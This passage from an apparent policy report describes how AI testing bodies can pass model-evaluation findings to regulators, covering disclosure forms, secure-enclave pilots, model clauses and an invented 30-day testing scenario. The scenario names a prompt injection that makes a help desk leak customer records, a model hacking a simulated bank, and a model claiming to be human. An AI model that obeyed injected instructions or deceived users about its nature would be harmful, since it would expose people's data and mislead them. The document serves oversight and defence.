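| Form | What the regulator gets | When to use it | Main drawback |
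|---|---|---|---|
| Short warning | One page naming the model, the fault and any immediate precautions | Urgent danger | Too little detail to repeat the test |
| Redacted summary | Test conditions, failure rate and a harmless example | Most findings | May omit what a specialist needs |
| Full report | Everything, including transcripts | When the regulator must repeat a complex test | Creates another copy of dangerous or secret material |
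| Supervised reading room | The full report, to read but not to copy | Working attacks and the lab's technical secrets | The reader may struggle to prove later what it said |
| Seconded staff | A place on the testing team for one of its employees | Tests that need the regulator's expertise | Uses scarce staff, who may learn more than the finding |
| Sealed query | Answers to its own questions, without seeing the model | Questions that the lab must not see in advance | Nobody has shown that it works for the largest models |

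A testing body should normally start by sharing a finding in the least revealing form that lets the regulator act, and provide more detail if the regulator explains why it needs it. A summary that leaves something out should state whether the missing material would affect the conclusion.

Reading rooms have worked in other fields. In American patent cases, experts read a company's source code on a secured computer at the offices of the company's lawyers. They take no copies away, and every inspection is logged. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. For AI findings, the testing body could keep a sealed copy of whatever the regulator's employee read, together with her notes, and produce both if a dispute arose.

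Secondment gives a regulator the fullest understanding of a test. Governments are interested in staff exchanges, at least between testing bodies. Britain and Canada agreed in October to explore them, along with coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). A lab may worry that the seconded employee will go back to her regulator and build a case against it from memory. American law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work at a bank they examined. A regulator could similarly keep her off enforcement cases against the lab for a year. But a regulator with only one AI specialist could hardly spare her from those cases, and would do better to ask for a summary.

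### Testing a model without seeing it

Normally, either the lab sees the tester's questions or the tester gets a copy of the model. A secure enclave can avoid both. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the company running the computer cannot read it. The processor signs a digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave. The lab and the tester each check the fingerprint, approve the code and send their encrypted material. The enclave then runs the test, sends the answers to whichever side they agreed on, and shuts down.

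*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial of this method by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with staff from the British institute and Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call, of which moving the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) puts the running time at "under two hours", which is consistent with these figures.

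The trial showed that a government body and a lab could agree on a test and enforce the agreement through software. It did not show that the method works for a frontier model, which needs many processors working together. The trial did not examine whether the timing of messages between those processors might reveal secrets about the model. It also did not hide the model's architecture, meaning the design of its internal parts. Because everything in the trial was public, neither side had to trust the enclave with anything valuable. Although an enclave protects secrets, it does not create a right to test, because a lab can refuse any question under this arrangement.

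In a second pilot in 2026, Google DeepMind let AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute put questions to a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators could not see the model, and Google could not see their questions, according to Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial did not go this far, because neither side put confidential assets at risk.

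The technical report on the pilot, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), describes what remains to be done. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and AVERI could not inspect all of it. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud service and helped to verify the enclave, although enclaves are meant to protect users from an untrustworthy cloud provider. The pilot used one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips to hold it.

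The report identifies legal agreements and code review, rather than computing, as the main bottleneck. A regulator could therefore save time by settling the legal agreements with a lab in advance. CAISI has also started to study these methods under a research agreement with OpenMined, which NIST announced in March (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026).

The MHRA could use an enclave to keep a set of dosing questions secret, so that no lab could train its model to pass them. But in the 2026 pilot, Google could not see the model's responses either. If the MHRA used the same arrangement, the lab wouldn't know which doses its model had got wrong until the MHRA told it, and the MHRA would have to reveal some of its secret questions to get the fault fixed.

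### Research centres as intermediaries

If a regulator has no staff with security clearance, someone else must read a classified finding and write a version that its staff may see. In the United States, federally funded research and development centres might do this. These are outside organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that do long-term research for a sponsoring agency. In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu recommends that the Defense Department designate such centres as independent assessors of frontier AI.

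The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the government. Their sponsors restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on money from the labs they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision about a model. Liu accepts that adding an assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable.

The proposal is for the centre to check the government's classified cyber tests, but the centre could also inform sector regulators. It could hold the full report, answer an OCC examiner's questions and prepare a summary that leaves out classified material. The agency that classified the material would still have to approve the summary. The testing agreement would also have to name the centre as a recipient, because it is a contractor, not an agency.

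A centre sponsored by the Defense Department may know a lot about hacking but little about children's medicines. MITRE, which runs one of the centres Liu names, has also run research centres for the health department and the Treasury, so it might be a better choice for the FDA or the OCC. Another possibility is a new centre under the Commerce Department, which the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* recommends. It would be in the same department as CAISI but would take longer to set up.

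### Transferring, recording and updating

The testing body should send each finding to the named contact and phone the deputy if nobody acknowledges it within a working day. Every finding must include the model version, the state of the safeguards, the exact question or a close equivalent, the number of attempts and failures, and a list of what the testers did not try.

After 20 working days, the regulator should tell the testers what it did about a finding, or why it did nothing. One sentence is enough, and the regulator need not reveal an open inquiry. Without this reply, testers would not learn which findings were useful and might keep sending kinds that nobody reads.

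Findings can go out of date quickly. The British institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped people develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Within a day, Anthropic fixed one of the faults METR had found in its monitoring. A regulator that received only the original finding could spend months questioning companies about a fault that no longer existed.

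The lab should tell the testing body when it changes the model, its filters or its tools, since outsiders often cannot see these changes. The testing body can then repeat the questions. It should also keep access to the old version, because otherwise it may be unable to tell whether the lab repaired the fault or the test gave a different result the second time. If the original finding was wrong, the testing body should tell everyone who received it that it has been withdrawn and why.

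### Model clauses

The following wording is for an agreement between a lab, a testing body and the regulators that will receive findings. A lawyer would have to adapt it to each country's law.

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The testing body may give findings to the regulators listed below so that they can protect patients, users of financial services, consumers and people whose data the model handles. Nobody may use a finding to help the lab's competitors. |
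| Recipients | Each regulator will name one contact and one deputy, and the testing body will send findings only to them. They may show a finding to colleagues who need it for the purpose above, and will keep a list of everyone who reads it. |
| Use limit | A regulator may rely on a finding to ask questions, open an inquiry, warn the public or require a correction. It may not use the finding as evidence for a penalty against the lab. It may use any evidence it gathers with its own powers, even if the finding led it there. The lab loses this protection if it knowingly misled the testers. |
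| Onward sharing | A regulator may pass on a finding only with the testing body's written consent. The testing body will ask for the lab's views and answer within five working days. If a court or legislature demands the finding, the regulator will tell the testing body and the lab where the law allows, and will ask for confidential treatment. |
| Urgent danger | If people could soon die or suffer serious injury, or an essential service could soon fail, the testing body will warn the lab and the relevant regulators the same day. They need not wait for corrections or consent before telling affected firms and the public how to protect themselves. They will leave out details that would help an attacker. |
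| Audit | The testing body and the regulators will record every transfer, reader and use. Each year an independent auditor will check the records and publish the number of findings sent, held back and acted on. The lab may see the entries about its own model, except those that would reveal an open inquiry. |

The use limit is the clause most likely to cause an argument. There is little evidence on whether labs need one, so the parties could agree to drop it after two years unless the auditor finds that the lab would have refused some access without it. Some regulators may also lack the legal power to agree in advance not to use evidence.

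The provision on courts gives the lab time to object to a demand for disclosure but cannot override a court order. A lab could realistically expect such demands. In 2020 an American federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

### Four findings in 30 days

Suppose a lab gives AISI a new model 30 days before its public release, a period taken from Executive Order 14409. An earlier paper by Charnock and colleagues describes test periods from under a week to more than 20 working days, so 30 calendar days is generous. The example is set in Britain because a different regulator covers each of the four fields there. Day 1 is a Monday, the lab releases the model on day 31, and all the results are invented.

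| Day | Who learns | What they learn | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contacts at all four regulators | AISI has begun testing an unreleased model, and on which subjects | Entry in a confidential register, without the lab's name |
| 5 | MHRA | The model more than doubles a child's painkiller dose if the weight is in pounds | Short warning |
| 9 | NCSC | With safeguards off, the model broke into a simulated bank in 7 of 10 attempts, through an unknown flaw in a file-transfer program | Full report |
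| 11 | MHRA | The exact questions, the model version and the error rate: 37 of 40 | Redacted summary |
| 15 | Bank of England | The success rate, cost and conditions of the break-ins, but not the program's name | Redacted summary |
| 16 | Two cleared Bank supervisors | How the whole attack works | Reading room |
| 17 | MHRA | The lab's repair works for pounds, but the model gets 9 of 50 doses wrong if the weight is in stones and pounds | Update |
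| 17 | ICO | Hidden instructions in a document made a test help desk disclose customer records in 12 of 40 attempts | Redacted summary |
| 18–19 | An ICO security specialist | How often the leak occurs in a more typical help desk: 5 of 40 attempts | Secondment |
| 24 | Bank of England | The program's name, now that its maker has repaired the flaw | Update |
| 25 | MHRA | After a second repair, the model makes no errors in 200 questions | Update |
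| 30 | CMA | AISI tested for deception, has no finding to share yet, and will test again by day 40 | Register entry |

AISI tells the lab about each finding on the day it confirms it. It also reports the dosing error to the MHRA that day, because it reproduced the error on the version customers will get. The model seems to treat pounds as kilograms, so a child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms) gets the dose for a child of 44 kilograms, which is 2.2 times the correct dose.

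AISI originally counted 46 errors in 50 questions. During the correction period, the lab points out that ten of the questions did not give a unit of weight. AISI drops them, which changes the figure but not the conclusion. The MHRA prepares a notice for makers of dosing software, and after the second repair it revises the notice, advising them to test mixed units before adopting the model. Finding no errors in 200 questions is reassuring, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

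The Bank of England might reasonably object to waiting six days for its summary, but AISI graded the break-ins as serious rather than as a threat to an essential service, because the simulated bank had no security team to fight back. The NCSC gets the full report at once so that it can alert the maker of the file-transfer program. The two supervisors who are told on day 16 about the attack cannot tell banks which program has the flaw until the maker has repaired it, since attackers could learn of the flaw too. From day 24 they can ask each bank whether it has installed the repair.

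AISI confirms the leak of customer records on day 11 and sends the ICO a summary after the correction period. AISI built the first help desk itself, so the ICO's specialist suggests one closer to those British companies use. The leak occurs less often in that set-up, but often enough for the ICO to draft guidance that it can publish on release day. The ICO also asks AISI to let the Bank of England see the summary, because banks run help desks. The lab does not object, and AISI agrees.

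AISI holds back the finding meant for the CMA. The model told users that it was human in 3 of 100 conversations with its safeguards off, and in none of 100 in the version for release. Chance alone could produce a difference that small, so the result doesn't show that the safeguards solved the problem. The CMA could do little with it, and an unproven accusation against a named company could cause harm if it leaked. Nobody outside the test can use the model before day 31, so waiting does little harm.

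AISI will therefore hold 1,000 conversations with the public version by day 40 and send the CMA the result. A fixed date matters because staff busy with the next model could easily forget a finding they have held back.

### How the procedure can fail

| Failure | Early sign | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Findings are too vague to act on | The regulator's first reply asks for the version or the question | Share of findings that need clarification before use |
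| The regulator has no cleared staff | Reports wait for someone who may open them | Days between sending a finding and its first reading |
| A lab narrows access | Shorter tests, missing model versions, more refusals | Days, versions and refused requests, by lab |
| Warnings arrive after release | AISI is still grading findings on launch day | Share of serious findings that reach the regulator before release |
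| People mistake silence for approval | A company cites a test as proof of safety | Number of misleading claims the testing body has to correct |

Vague findings often result from too much redaction. A finding such as "The model may give unsafe medical advice" is true of every chatbot, so regulators can't act on it. If several regulators ask the same question about a summary, the testing body should add the answer to its standard form.

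Security vetting can take months, so a regulator that waits for its first classified finding before applying may not have anyone cleared before the test ends. It needs at least two cleared people so that one can cover when the other is away. Until it has them, a cleared intermediary can prepare summaries, but the regulator should record how often it relies on the intermediary.

Access has to be measured separately for each lab, because a total for all labs could stay the same while one lab withdrew. Kelly reported that when Anthropic left AISI out of its testing of Mythos 5.1, a Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. Labs that can decide when to be assessed may also choose times when they expect good results. If tests keep getting shorter, a run of mild findings should therefore worry a regulator more than reassure it.

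A warning may be late because the testing body delayed it, for example while two testers argued for a week about a grade, or because the lab supplied the release version only a few days before launch. The records should show the cause of the delay, since a stricter deadline for testers would fix only the first problem.

The effect of issuing no warning is harder to measure. A bank's risk committee may hear that AISI tested a model, see no warning, and assume that the model is safe for its help desk. Charnock and colleagues warn that saying only that an assessment took place can create a false sense of security. The register should therefore list what testers did not examine as well as what they did. Bank supervisors could also check whether banks cite government tests in their risk assessments, and ask the banks what they think those tests covered.

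Two overall measures would show whether the procedure works. One is the median number of days between confirming a finding and telling the regulator. In the invented case, the MHRA waited 0 days and the Bank and the ICO 6 days each, so the median was 6. Adding the CMA's finding, which was still waiting on day 30, doesn't change the median, but it should be counted so that a testing body can't improve its record by holding back slow cases. The measure is a median because a mean could not include a wait that hasn't ended.

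The other is the share of findings acted on, meaning the regulator questioned a firm, issued a warning, or changed a rule, a decision or its guidance. In the invented case, regulators acted on all three findings sent, or three of four if the total includes the CMA's. A target of 100% would be a mistake, because it would encourage regulators to send pointless letters. With so few findings a year, a single finding can change the percentage a lot, so the auditor should publish the underlying counts and read a sample of the cases where nobody acted.
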